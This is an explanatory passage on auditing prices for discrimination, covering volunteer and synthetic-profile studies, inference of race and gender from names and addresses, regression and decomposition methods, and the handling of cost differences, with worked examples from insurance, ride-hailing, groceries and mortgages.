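The price differences by birthplace are much larger than the noise. The quote for a driver born in Morocco always differed by more than €5 from the quote for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan, and it was usually higher. The 2021 audit that this study updated found the same pattern, with differences of up to €1,000 between drivers born in Laos and drivers born in Milan.

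The results for gender are harder to interpret. The mean difference of €4 is smaller than the €7 between identical queries, so there is no sign that women paid more overall. But 11% of the pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 2% of the identical queries. When the researchers averaged the five cheapest quotes instead, 22% of the pairs differed by more than €5, in both directions. Gender apparently changed some quotes without consistently favouring either sex, which an auditor could not see from the mean alone.

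The identical queries also show why the median is useful. Almost all of them returned matching prices, so a mean difference of €7 implies that the few exceptions differed by hundreds of euros on average.

The averages do not describe Italian drivers as a whole, because every combination of fields counts equally and a widowed jobseeker has the same weight as a married employee. Insurers can also decline to quote, and one company made fewer offers to profiles born in Morocco. When the cheapest insurer declines, the lowest quote rises even if no insurer has changed its price. Auditors should therefore count missing offers as well as compare prices.

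### Language models and buyers' names

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) adapted the Chicago car study to test whether an AI model recommends different prices for buyers with different names. They asked Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, to recommend a first offer to a 30-year-old bank systems analyst who wanted to buy a car. They varied only the buyer's name, using 125 names associated with white, black and Hispanic women and men, and collected 25,000 responses. For half of these, the prompt also stated the buyer's ethnicity and gender.

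When buyers were identified by name alone, the average prices for the six groups were within $11 of one another, at about $29,535. When the prompt stated ethnicity and gender, they were within about $20. Only one of the four differences between ethnic groups was statistically distinguishable from zero: when the prompt stated ethnicity, Jev's average price was $12.30 lower for black buyers than for white buyers. These differences are tiny compared with the price gaps at the Chicago dealers.

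The earlier study *What's in a Name?* (2024) found much larger gaps. It asked GPT-4 and other language models how much to offer a named person for a bicycle or a car, and the suggestions varied with the race and gender that the name implied. The variation almost disappeared when the prompt included a number as a reference point. Jev chose from ten listed prices between $28,750 and $30,895, which may have had the same effect. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence about a model that has to suggest a price without a reference number.

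Names are also an imprecise way to signal a group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found that one language model read 93% of its black-associated names as lower in social status, while no model read a white-associated name that way. A price difference between two names might therefore reflect presumed income. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that, across 14.8 million prompts, the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on how the prompt signalled the group. It is safer to use several kinds of signal and report the results for each.

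### Volunteers and the Tinder prices

Volunteers can bring real locations, devices, purchase histories and other features that artificial profiles lack. They are also the only practical source of offered prices for an outsider who wants to estimate the average gap.

Consumers International's *A Consumer Investigation into Personalised Pricing* (2022), produced with the Mozilla Foundation, used 528 mystery shoppers to study the dating app Tinder, with 48 in South Korea and 96 in each of five other countries. The organisers set quotas for age, gender, sexual preference and location. Between May and September 2021, the shoppers signed up, then sent screenshots of their registration details and the price of one month of Tinder Plus, a paid subscription.

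People aged 30–49 saw prices that were 65.3% higher on average than those for people aged 18–29. That figure is the simple average of six national differences, which ranged from 2.3% in Brazil to 103.2% in the Netherlands, where the average price was $9.98 for the younger group and $20.08 for the older group. Men's and women's prices differed by at most 6.5% in any country, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The study could not have detected a small gender gap, because it had only 48 women and 48 men in most countries and prices varied widely, from $4.99 to $26.99 in the US.

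Age did not explain all the price differences, since six heterosexual women aged 18–29 in South Korean cities were shown prices from $5.59 to $22.36. Consumers International suggested that Tinder was using further personal data. This is possible, but showing people random prices to test demand would produce the same spread. Random pricing would not explain the age difference, however, because it would not favour people under 30 so strongly in five countries. According to Deccan Herald's *Tinder to stop charging older users more for premium features*, the company responded to the findings by saying it would stop charging older users more.

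### The Instacart test

The best-known recent case centres on random price tests. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union into the US grocery delivery service Instacart. In each of five sessions in September 2025, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their online carts at the same time and took screenshots. Most joined by video call, but in one session 14 people sat together in a conference room, so location could not explain differences in the prices they saw. Of the 437 people who submitted data, 193 provided usable screenshots.

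About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. The total for a basket varied by about 7%. At a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, for example, some volunteers saw a total of $114.34 and others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

This is evidence that shoppers saw different prices, but it does not establish a gap between protected groups. The researchers looked for such gaps by comparing average prices by age, race, gender and income, for single items and whole baskets. They found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. This result is easy to overlook because news coverage focused on the price variation.

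Instacart replied that the prices came from short, randomised tests, and that neither it nor its retail partners used personal, demographic or behavioural data about individuals to set item prices. It also rejected the investigators' estimate that the differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. This objection is partly justified, because the estimate applies the 7% spread to a whole year's shopping, and a household assigned prices at random would sometimes get the lower ones. However, the company told the investigators that food brands advertising on Instacart might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. The prices customers see after discounts could therefore depend on such data even if item prices do not.

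The lack of a gap between groups is consistent with Instacart's explanation but does not prove it. The researchers compared shoppers within each store, so they could not have found a gap caused by price differences between stores in neighbourhoods with different populations. Some volunteers also created new accounts for the test, and these had no history on which to base a price.

Instacart ended the item price tests on 22 December 2025. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on the platform.

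### Separating group differences from noise and experiments

Prices change for many reasons, so an auditor who collects women's prices in the morning and men's in the afternoon will record any midday price rise as a gender gap. The best protection is to request both prices at once, as the Instacart volunteers did. Where that is impossible, the auditor should randomise the order. In Chicago, where testers went in random order, dealers quoted whichever tester came first about $200 more. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would have made the gaps look about $200 larger if the white men had always gone second.

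Repeated identical requests show how much prices vary by themselves, as they did in the Italian audit. But they do not reliably reveal a randomised price experiment, because a seller may assign each account a price once and never change it. Suppose a retailer randomly assigns half of its accounts a price of 60 and the other half a price of 40. An auditor with one female and one male account might see 60 and 40 on every one of fifty visits and mistake this for pricing by gender. The auditor needs many accounts of each type, because further visits with the same two would show the same prices.

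Even then, a gap can arise by chance. If the retailer in this experiment set prices by coin toss, ten female and ten male accounts would show a gap of 8 or more, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The gap in the running example is 8.

Carry-over between profiles can also distort the prices collected. If one profile looks at a product and leaves, the site may offer the next profile on the same computer a discount to win back a hesitant buyer. Auditors who use artificial profiles therefore start each session with a clean browser, and often a new internet address. Volunteers, however, should keep their browsing data when the aim is to measure the average gap, because clearing it would erase the histories that may cause the gap. The shoppers in the Tinder study registered on the app for the test, so the study could not show how prices respond to long use.

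Volunteers also differ from typical customers. Suppose the retailer in the running example sells to the general public, but the volunteers are mostly bargain hunters, and only 20% of the women and 20% of the men among them have the purchase history. Both groups of volunteers would then see an average price of 44, and the gap of 8 would not appear in the results. Many of the Instacart volunteers were active members of Consumer Reports, and all of them could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once. Quotas help only if they match the seller's customers. If an auditor recruits women and men of the same ages for a service whose female users are younger than its male users, the results will not show any gap that arises through age.

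### Published transactions and company records

Researchers can use published transaction data, such as the household purchases that Barnes and Brounstein analysed, without recruiting volunteers, and the data can cover far more people. But these data contain only the prices people paid, which are often years old, and seldom show which offers or coupons a customer received. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a buyer who bargained well from one who got a good first offer.

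In a 1996 analysis of a US household spending survey, Pinelopi Goldberg found no statistically significant difference between the average prices that white and minority buyers paid for new cars, although prices varied more among black buyers. Goldberg argued that this was compatible with Ayres and Siegelman's Chicago tests, since dealers might make higher first offers to black customers even if average final prices were equal. The Chicago tests measured how dealers treated people who bargained identically, whereas the survey recorded what people paid when they chose their own dealers and bargained in their own ways.

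The seller's records are the best source when an auditor can get them. If they include every offer, the auditor can calculate the average gap across all customers without sampling volunteers or inventing profiles. With access to the pricing system as well, the auditor can change the gender on each customer's record and see whether the price changes. For the retailer in the running example, the auditor would find a gap of 8 in the records, but changing the gender would not change the prices. Together, these results suggest that the pricing system uses a proxy for gender.

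Company records can still be misleading. A log may show the price the algorithm calculated but not that the app failed to deliver a coupon, or it may include only completed sales. The company may also choose which months to hand over. An auditor can check the log against screenshots that a few volunteers take of the prices they see. A harder problem is that many retailers have never recorded their customers' gender, and far fewer have recorded race than gender.

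## Estimating the gap when customers' gender or race is not recorded

A retailer may log every price it offers without recording the gender or race of the customers who see it. Usually the firm had no reason to ask. Sometimes the law forbids it. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect the race of people who apply for credit cards or car loans, although mortgage lenders must. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives two more reasons from healthcare: the cost of collecting the data and people's fear that an honest answer will lead to discrimination.

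An auditor can ask a sample of customers their gender or race, link the log to a dataset that has this information, infer gender from first names, infer race from surnames and addresses, or compare neighbourhoods instead of people. Each option is generally cheaper but less reliable than the one before it.

### Asking customers, or finding the answer elsewhere

The retailer already has the prices, so the auditor only needs to ask each person their gender or race. In the running example, if a random 200 women and 200 men answer, the estimated gap will usually be within about 1.8 of the true gap of 8.

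The people who answer are rarely a random sample, though. Suppose customers with the purchase history answer twice as often as the rest. The gap among respondents is then 7.24, by the same arithmetic as for page views. Here the auditor can repair the damage, because the log shows that half of all customers saw the price of 60. Giving half of the total weight to respondents who saw that price brings the estimate back to 8. The repair works as long as women and men who saw the same price are equally likely to answer. (Rewarding respondents with a discount code is a bad idea, since it changes the prices that the auditor wants to measure.)

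*Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing* (Heidary, van der Rest and Custers, 2024) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exemption applies. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin but not gender. Explicit consent is one exemption, but customers must be free to refuse, so an audit that relies on consent will always have gaps in its data. Guessing ethnicity from a surname does not necessarily avoid the problem, because the guess may also count as sensitive data.

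US lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will not affect the application and will be used only to check compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). A shop could make the same promise, and customers would have more reason to believe it if the pricing team never saw the answers. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points to trusted third parties, which can link race to prices without showing the firm anybody's race.

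Customers' gender or race is sometimes recorded in another dataset. For example, North Carolina's public voter register lists voters' names and self-reported race. Matching customers to such a register leaves out those who are not registered to vote, and a common name can lead to a match with the wrong person.

### Inferring gender and race from names and addresses

To estimate gender, an auditor can look up each customer's first name in a table of births and see what share of people with that name are female. This works well for most names, but badly for names that women and men share, names from countries the table does not cover, and customers who gave only an initial.

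Race is harder. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with an address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and Republican staff in Congress called it junk science. The method itself is a short calculation with Bayes' rule:

P(A | surname, area) = P(A | surname) × P(area | A) / [the sum of the same product over all groups].

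Suppose that group A makes up 20% of the population and group B the rest. Of the people who share a customer's surname, 40% belong to group A. Three in every 10,000 members of group A live in the customer's postcode, compared with one in every 10,000 members of group B.

1. The surname gives starting probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.
2. Multiplying each by the share of that group who live in the postcode gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for A and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for B.
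3. Dividing by the total, 0.00018, gives a probability of 67% for A and 33% for B.

Taken separately, the surname and the postcode each make B more likely, since only 40% of people with the surname and 43% of people in the postcode belong to A. But both figures are about double the national 20%, so together they make A more likely. An extended version of the method also multiplies by how common the first name is in each group. If this customer's first name is twice as common in group B, the two products become equal and the probability of A drops to 50%.

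The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among members of the same group. Xin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

They also tested the extended method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, assigning each person to the most likely group. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black, and of those it labelled white, 86% had described themselves as white. But the method also labelled 32% of self-described Black voters as white.

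### What mislabelling does to the gap

Suppose the auditor of the running example infers gender from first names and mislabels a random 10% of the women and 10% of the men. The customers labelled as women are then 90% women and 10% men, so their average price is 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 46 = 53.2. The average for those labelled as men is 46.8, so the measured gap is 6.4, while the true gap is 8.

If two groups are the same size and a fraction e of each is misclassified, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. An auditor who knows the error rate can therefore recover the true gap. For example, if the error rate is 10% and the measured gap is 6.4, the true gap is 6.4 divided by 0.8, or 8.

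Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap much more when one group is small. If group A is only 10% of customers and the error rate is still 10% in both groups, half of the people labelled A really belong to B. A gap of 8 would appear as 3.9, even though 90% of the labels are right. Xin and colleagues prove that, in general, mislabelling makes each group's measured average a weighted average of the true averages of the groups whose members received that label.

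All this assumes that the errors are unrelated to prices. *Fairness Under Unawareness* gives an example from lending in which the errors are related to the outcome, loan approval. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 applicants belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30 of 100 do. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group finds a gap of 100 points, because everyone labelled advantaged was approved and everyone labelled disadvantaged was rejected.

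Chen, Kallus and colleagues propose weighting each person by probability instead of assigning a label. Someone with a 70% chance of being a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. In the lending example, this gives the correct 40 points.

Weighting is not always the better method. The table applies both methods to the running example, with gender inferred either from first names or from purchase history. A sensible auditor would not infer gender from purchase history, because it sets the price in this example, but auditors regularly infer race from addresses, which often affect prices.

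| Basis for inferring gender | How the retailer sets prices | True gap | Gap with likeliest labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names, 90% accurate | Purchase history only | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Purchase history | Purchase history only | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Purchase history | Purchase history, with 3 off for women | 5 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Purchase history | Purchase history, with 3 added for women | 11 | 21.2 | 8.5 |

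Weighting gives the right answer when women and men with the same proxy value pay the same average price. If women pay more than men with the same proxy value, weighting understates women's average and overstates men's. The error in each group's average equals the covariance between price and group membership among customers with the same proxy value, averaged over all customers and divided by the group's share of customers. In the last row of the table, the error is 0.63/0.5 = 1.26 for each gender, so the estimated gap is about 8.5 when the true gap is 11.

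The Princeton Review set its prices by ZIP code alone. Weighting those prices by each area's ethnic composition would therefore have given the right gap, provided that its customers in each area had the same ethnic mix as the residents.

Using first names requires the opposite assumption, that names are unrelated to price among customers of the same gender. Dividing by 0.8 relies on this assumption. Xin and colleagues describe BIRDiE, a more elaborate correction of this kind for race, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location.

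### Two tests against reported race

On real data, the two methods can err in opposite directions. Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested them on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' reported race. They inferred race from addresses alone and compared the estimated gaps in approval rates with the gaps based on reported race. Labelling each applicant with their most likely race overstated the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated it. Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label.

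Xin and colleagues ran their test on car insurance prices. They assigned each voter in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes the average monthly quote for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then compared prices between groups, once by reported race and once by inferred race. To isolate the effect of mislabelling, they also replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported group and recalculated the gaps using the inferred labels.

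| Gap relative to white voters, $ per month | Reported race | Inferred race | Mislabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | 2.52 |

Mislabelling alone would have reduced the measured gap for Black voters by about a third, but the measured gap was 29% too large. This is probably because the method uses addresses and tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area. The voters it labels Black therefore live disproportionately in mostly Black ZIP codes, and insurers price by ZIP code.

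These quotes vary only with ZIP code, age and gender, so address matters more than it would at most shops. For a retailer that ignores location, I expect the shrinkage to be the larger effect.

### How much the data can establish

An auditor who makes neither assumption can still work out which gaps are possible. In the first-name example, if the auditor has the retailer's log, which lists names and prices, and a births table, which lists names and genders, neither dataset has both price and gender.

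Of every 100 customers with mostly female names, 90 are women and 66 saw the price of 60, according to the log. Between 56 and 66 of those who saw it were women, because the group includes only 10 men. Of every 100 customers with mostly male names, 10 are women and 34 saw the price of 60, so anywhere from none to all 10 of the women saw it. Across both groups, between 56% and 76% of women saw the higher price. The share of men who saw it is 44% if the share of women is 56%, and 24% if the share of women is 76%, so the gap is between 2.4 and 10.4.

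This range contains the true gap of 8 and the estimates of 6.4 and 5.1. The data are not enough to determine which is right, but they do show that women face higher prices on average.

Kallus and colleagues prove that such a range is generally unavoidable. Unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome, different gaps fit the two datasets equally well, and collecting more of the same data cannot show which gap is correct. An extra assumption can reduce the range to a single figure. One such assumption is that people with the same proxy value have the same average outcome whatever their group, but Kallus and colleagues consider this often unrealistic. Their proofs cover yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a customer saw the price of 60, and they note that the results extend to outcomes with more levels.

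The range can be too wide to be useful. In a test on 14,903 mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues used county, income or both to stand in for race. Every range contained both the true gap in approval rates and zero, so an auditor could not tell from them whether there was a gap. Adding income to county barely helped. In such a case, an auditor would do better to survey a few hundred customers, because their answers would put price and gender or race in the same dataset.

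### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of people

Without customers' names, an auditor may have only prices by area and census data. Suppose a city has two areas with equal numbers of customers. Group A makes up 80% of customers in the first area, where the average price is 12, and 20% in the second, where the average price is 10.

If everyone in an area faces the same average price, group A's average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6 and group B's is 10.4, a gap of 1.2. The price gap between the areas is 2, so reporting that as the racial gap would overstate the racial gap by two-thirds.

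If prices also differ by group within areas, the gap could be almost anything. Let d be the amount by which group A pays more than group B in the same area, assumed to be the same in both. The average price gap is then 1.2 + 0.64d. With d at −1 it falls to 0.56, and with d at −3 it becomes −0.72, so group A would pay less overall even though the area where most of its members live is dearer. The area averages are 12 and 10 in every case. (The Illinois insurance data that Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analyse are also at ZIP-code level.)

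### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to report their trips. The city publishes the fares with approximate times and places but no information about riders. This is one of the largest public records of algorithmic prices, but researchers who want to study race with it have to use the racial makeup of neighbourhoods in place of riders' own race.

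Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, analysed about 68 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019, after removing shared rides and incomplete records from an initial 100 million or so. They calculated the average fare per mile in each census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, then compared tracts below and above a given percentage of non-white residents. They repeated this at many percentages and combined the differences, measured in standard deviations.

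The combined difference was −0.32 for drop-offs and −0.22 for pick-ups. The minus sign means that tracts with fewer non-white residents had lower fares per mile. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Tracts with more residents over 40 also had lower fares, with larger differences of 0.69 and 0.66. Taxi fares had no statistically significant association with the share of non-white residents.

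The ride-hailing pattern is a real difference between areas, but it does not measure a gap between white and non-white riders. Pandey and Caliskan themselves say that nobody can assume a rider's demographics from where a car picks them up or drops them off. A white office worker going to a restaurant in a mostly Black area counts towards that area's average. Each tract also contributes one average, however many trips it had, and only 14% of the trips were in mostly non-white areas. Traffic may explain some of the difference, since trips that ended in less white tracts took longer per mile and fares rise with trip time.

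*Taxing Ride-sharing* (Leccese, 2024) avoids some of these problems by studying a change in prices. In January 2020 Chicago raised its ride tax from $0.72 to $3.00 for daytime trips to or from the centre, and to $1.25 for other trips. Leccese compared weekday fares shortly before and after the change, adjusting for the season. An area was classed as Black, white, Hispanic or Asian if at least 60% of its residents belonged to that group. Prices rose by $0.91 to $2.44 per ride from Black areas and by $0.72 to $2.06 from white areas. Prices rose more where public transport was scarce, which fits the idea that people with few alternatives pay more.

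Because the analysis compares each area with itself, lasting differences in traffic or trip length cannot easily explain the result. But the result measures the effect of a tax, so it does not show whether fares from Black areas were already higher before the tax. The analysis also leaves out areas without a 60% majority, and the remaining areas account for only about a fifth of trips.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, used a newer and larger dataset of 81 million ride-hailing trips and 5.8 million taxi trips from 2023. They predicted what each taxi trip would have cost with a ride-hailing company and found no good evidence that ride-hailing was more expensive. They compared drivers' hourly pay by race but did not compare riders' fares between racial groups or neighbourhoods.

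The older findings may not describe today's fares. Companies once charged a base fare plus rates per mile and per minute, with a surcharge at busy times, but Uber can now price each trip individually. *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, an online analysis last updated in September 2026, tracks how far fares from each area differ from the best-fitting standard rates. An unusually high fare could reflect the route, the hour or something about the rider, but the city's data contain no information about the rider.

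## Deciding which differences between customers to adjust for

In the running example, women's average price is 8 higher than men's, yet a woman and a man with the same purchase history always face the same price. The difference of 8 is the raw gap, which measures how much higher prices are for women as a group. The conditional gap is the average price gap that remains between women and men who are alike on the factors the auditor lists. It is zero here when purchase history is the listed factor.

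Choosing which differences to adjust for is partly a judgement about fairness. A legitimate factor is a difference between customers, such as the cost of serving them, that a stated standard accepts as a reason for different prices. Statistics can show how closely a factor tracks prices, but not whether it is an acceptable reason for them. For example, an auditor who adjusts for purchase history has accepted, knowingly or not, that it is fair for a shop to charge people more because they often choose expensive brands.

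### The regression and the condition behind it

Auditors usually estimate a conditional gap with a regression:

Pᵢ = μ + βAᵢ + γ₁X₁ᵢ + … + γₖXₖᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Pᵢ is the price offered to customer i, Aᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the X terms are the legitimate factors. The coefficient β is the conditional gap. With no X terms, β is the raw gap of 8. If the auditor adds a variable that is 1 for customers with the purchase history, its coefficient is 20 and β falls to zero.

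The corresponding fairness condition is conditional demographic parity, which Huang and Hooker define as

Pr(P = p | X = x, woman) = Pr(P = p | X = x, man)

for every price p and every combination of factors x. With no factors on the list, this is price parity. If the list contains every input to a pricing system that ignores gender, the system passes automatically, because customers with the same inputs get the same price.

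The regression tests less than the full condition, because it compares only average prices and assumes that the gap is the same for every kind of customer. Suppose the retailer charges women with the history 65 instead of 60, and women without it 35 instead of 40. Every woman is now charged 5 more or 5 less than a matching man, but the differences cancel out and β is exactly zero. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap within each category before combining the results.

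Regulators do not always specify which differences between customers to adjust for. Huang and Hooker describe a draft Colorado rule for life insurers that allows a limited set of approved controls, and proposed New York guidance that leaves the choice to the insurer. They recommend that auditors document the controls before examining the data. Otherwise a firm could try several sets of controls and report the one that gives the smallest gap.

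### Explained and unexplained parts

The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, named after a demographer and two economists, splits a raw gap in two:

gap = Σ (wₖ − mₖ)Mₖ + Σ wₖ(Wₖ − Mₖ).

For each category of customer k, wₖ and mₖ are the shares of women and men in that category, and Wₖ and Mₖ are the average prices they face. The first sum, usually called the explained part, is the gap that would exist if women faced the same prices as men in their category. The second sum, the unexplained part, comes from women facing different prices from men in the same category.

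In the running example, the explained part is 0.4 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 8, so purchase history accounts for the whole gap. Now suppose the retailer also charges women 3 more than men with the same history. Women now face prices of 63 and 43, so their average rises to 57 and the gap becomes 11. The explained part is still 8, and the unexplained part is 3.

The explained part of the price gap comes from women and men being spread differently across the categories the auditor chose. It isn't necessarily justified, because the auditor can choose any categories, including a variable that closely tracks gender. The unexplained part doesn't prove discrimination either, since it can include a cost difference that the auditor failed to record.

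The split can also depend on whose prices serve as the baseline. Suppose the retailer adds 5 for women with the history and nothing for other women, which makes the gap 11.5. With men's prices as the baseline, as in the formula above, the explained part is 8 and the unexplained part is 3.5. With women's prices, they are 10 and 1.5. The regression gives an unexplained gap of 2.5. An auditor who wants to know how much lower women's average price would be at men's prices should use men's prices as the baseline, which gives 3.5.

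### How much of the gap is cost

So far every customer has cost the retailer 20 to serve. Suppose customers with the purchase history cost 30 instead, perhaps because they return more of what they buy. The most profitable price for them is (100 + 30)/2 = 65, while the price for everyone else is still 40.

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offered price | 57.5 | 47.5 | 10 |
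| Average cost to serve | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Average markup | 30.5 | 24.5 | 6 |

The gap of 10 is made up of 4 from the higher cost of serving women and 6 from a higher markup. A retailer that added the same markup to every customer's cost would have a gap of 4, so the difference in cost can justify a gap of at most 4.

The cost difference could justify a gap of 4, but it adds only 2 to the actual gap. The most profitable price moves by half of any change in cost, so when the cost of serving customers with the history rose by 10, their price rose by only 5. If their cost went back to 20, the gap would fall from 10 to 8.

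Adding cost to the regression as another control would give the wrong answer here. Everyone who costs 30 has the history and everyone who costs 20 lacks it, so cost predicts price perfectly and β is zero. The regression attributes the whole gap to cost, including the markup of 6. The coefficient of 2.5 on cost is a warning sign, because it means that customers who cost 10 more face prices 25 higher. Subtracting each customer's cost from their price before comparing the groups avoids the problem, because each unit of cost then accounts for exactly one unit of price.

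The same difficulty affects the rule that Strack and Yang study, which requires price parity among customers who cost the same to serve. Differences in willingness to pay don't justify different prices under this rule, so the retailer fails when every customer costs 20. But when customers with the history cost 30, the retailer passes, because all customers who cost 30 face a price of 65 and all who cost 20 face a price of 40, whatever their gender. It would pass even if the difference in cost were a cent, because the rule doesn't limit how much more the retailer can charge customers who cost slightly more to serve. An auditor who uses the rule should also compare markups.

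### Leaving out a real cost

If an auditor has no data on costs, the whole gap of 10 looks like a difference in markup. Missing cost data can also hide a difference in markup. If women cost 15 to serve, men cost 20 and everyone is charged 50, the raw price gap is zero although the markup on women is 5 higher.

Car insurance in Illinois shows why it matters how a price comparison treats differences in cost. Huang and Hooker analysed quotes from 34 insurers for one standard driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The average annual premium was $482 in ZIP codes where at least half of the residents were non-white and $356 elsewhere, a raw gap of $126. Insurers' losses per vehicle were also higher in the mostly non-white areas, at $179 compared with $161.

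Subtracting those losses from the premiums leaves a gap of $108. If an auditor instead allows premiums to rise in proportion to losses, the gap is about $85. Huang and Hooker ran a separate regression for each insurer, controlling for losses and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, and found gaps of $34 to $158.

None of these adjustments is fully reliable. The loss figures are averages across all insurers for 2012–2014, while the quotes are from 2017. The industry also objected that such averages do not capture each company's own risks. The control for Chicago is debatable too, because it removes the effect of higher prices in the city from the measured gap, whether or not losses explain those prices.

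### Adjusting away the discrimination

An auditor can also adjust for too many differences between customers. Suppose the retailer wants to charge women more without recording gender, so it adds 3 to the price for anyone who browses women's clothing. If 90% of women and 10% of men do so, regardless of their purchase history, the raw gap rises from 8 to 10.4. Adjusting for purchase history leaves a conditional gap of 2.4. If the auditor also adjusts for browsing because it is one of the system's inputs, the gap drops to zero, which hides the surcharge.

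If a lender's model excludes race and gender, an audit that adjusts for every input will correctly find that neither attribute has any further effect on the decision. But the lender's choice of inputs, or its errors in estimating risk, may still disadvantage a group (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*).

The seller's own conduct can also create a misleading control. In the version of the running example with the app-only coupon, adjusting for who received the coupon would remove the whole gap of 11, including the 3 that came from unequal access to the app.

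Some variables are partly a legitimate factor and partly a proxy for group membership. Postcode affects the cost of delivery, but it is also correlated with ethnicity and income. An auditor who knows what each delivery cost should adjust for that figure instead of postcode. If only the postcode is available, it is safer to report the gap both with and without adjusting for it.

### Comparing profits instead

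Coots and colleagues compare profits across groups, which avoids having to choose a list of controls. If a lender sets interest rates that accurately reflect risk, its loans should be about equally profitable across groups. Higher profits on loans to one group suggest that those borrowers paid too much for the risk they posed.

They applied this test to 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women paid too much and Black borrowers too little.

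The researchers did not have the lender's risk scores, so they built their own model from the same inputs. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers, which fits the pattern in profits. They also checked whether the lender's target returns differed between groups. The targets were higher for Black and male borrowers, so those loans should have earned more, which is the opposite of the pattern in profits.

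A shop could run a similar test by comparing average markups, as in the table above. But the test can miss discrimination. Coots and colleagues note that if a lender turned away some minority applicants at random and offered fair terms to the rest, its profits on the loans it made would look normal. They also had to infer race and gender from names, which may have made the differences look smaller than they were.

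### Mortgages that carry little default risk for the lender

Mortgage lending is unusual because a study can adjust for the main cost difference between borrowers without knowing everything the lender knew. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies, guarantee many home loans against default and charge for this mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. With these guarantees, a lender has little reason to charge borrowers who are alike on those measures different amounts to cover the risk of default.

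Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this feature of the market to compare borrowers of equivalent risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The pattern was the same in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that serves many borrowers with less wealth or lower credit scores. An early draft of the paper (2018) put the difference on loans for home purchases at 0.08 percentage points (8 basis points), or about 14% of a lender's average profit on a loan.

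The design avoids both kinds of error, at least for default risk. Because of the guarantee, the comparison doesn't need to adjust for a long list of risk variables, any of which might be missing from the data. It also doesn't adjust for willingness to pay, so a higher rate for people who shop around less counts towards the gap. This matches US lending law as Coots and colleagues describe it, in which courts have accepted creditworthiness as a reason for such disparities but rejected "market forces".

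The main dispute is about upfront payments, which the interest rate leaves out. US borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront, each worth 1% of the loan, to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate in return for help with their upfront costs. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, argue that interest rates alone cannot establish discrimination, because a borrower with a higher rate may have paid less upfront.

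A study of FHA loans from 2014 and 2015 used data on rates, points and fees. On average, Black borrowers paid interest rates 8 basis points higher than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 10 basis points higher. Adjusting for credit score, location, week and lender reduced these gaps to 2 to 3 basis points. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid less in points, which offset the remaining gaps, and lenders offered every group virtually the same trade-off between rates and points.

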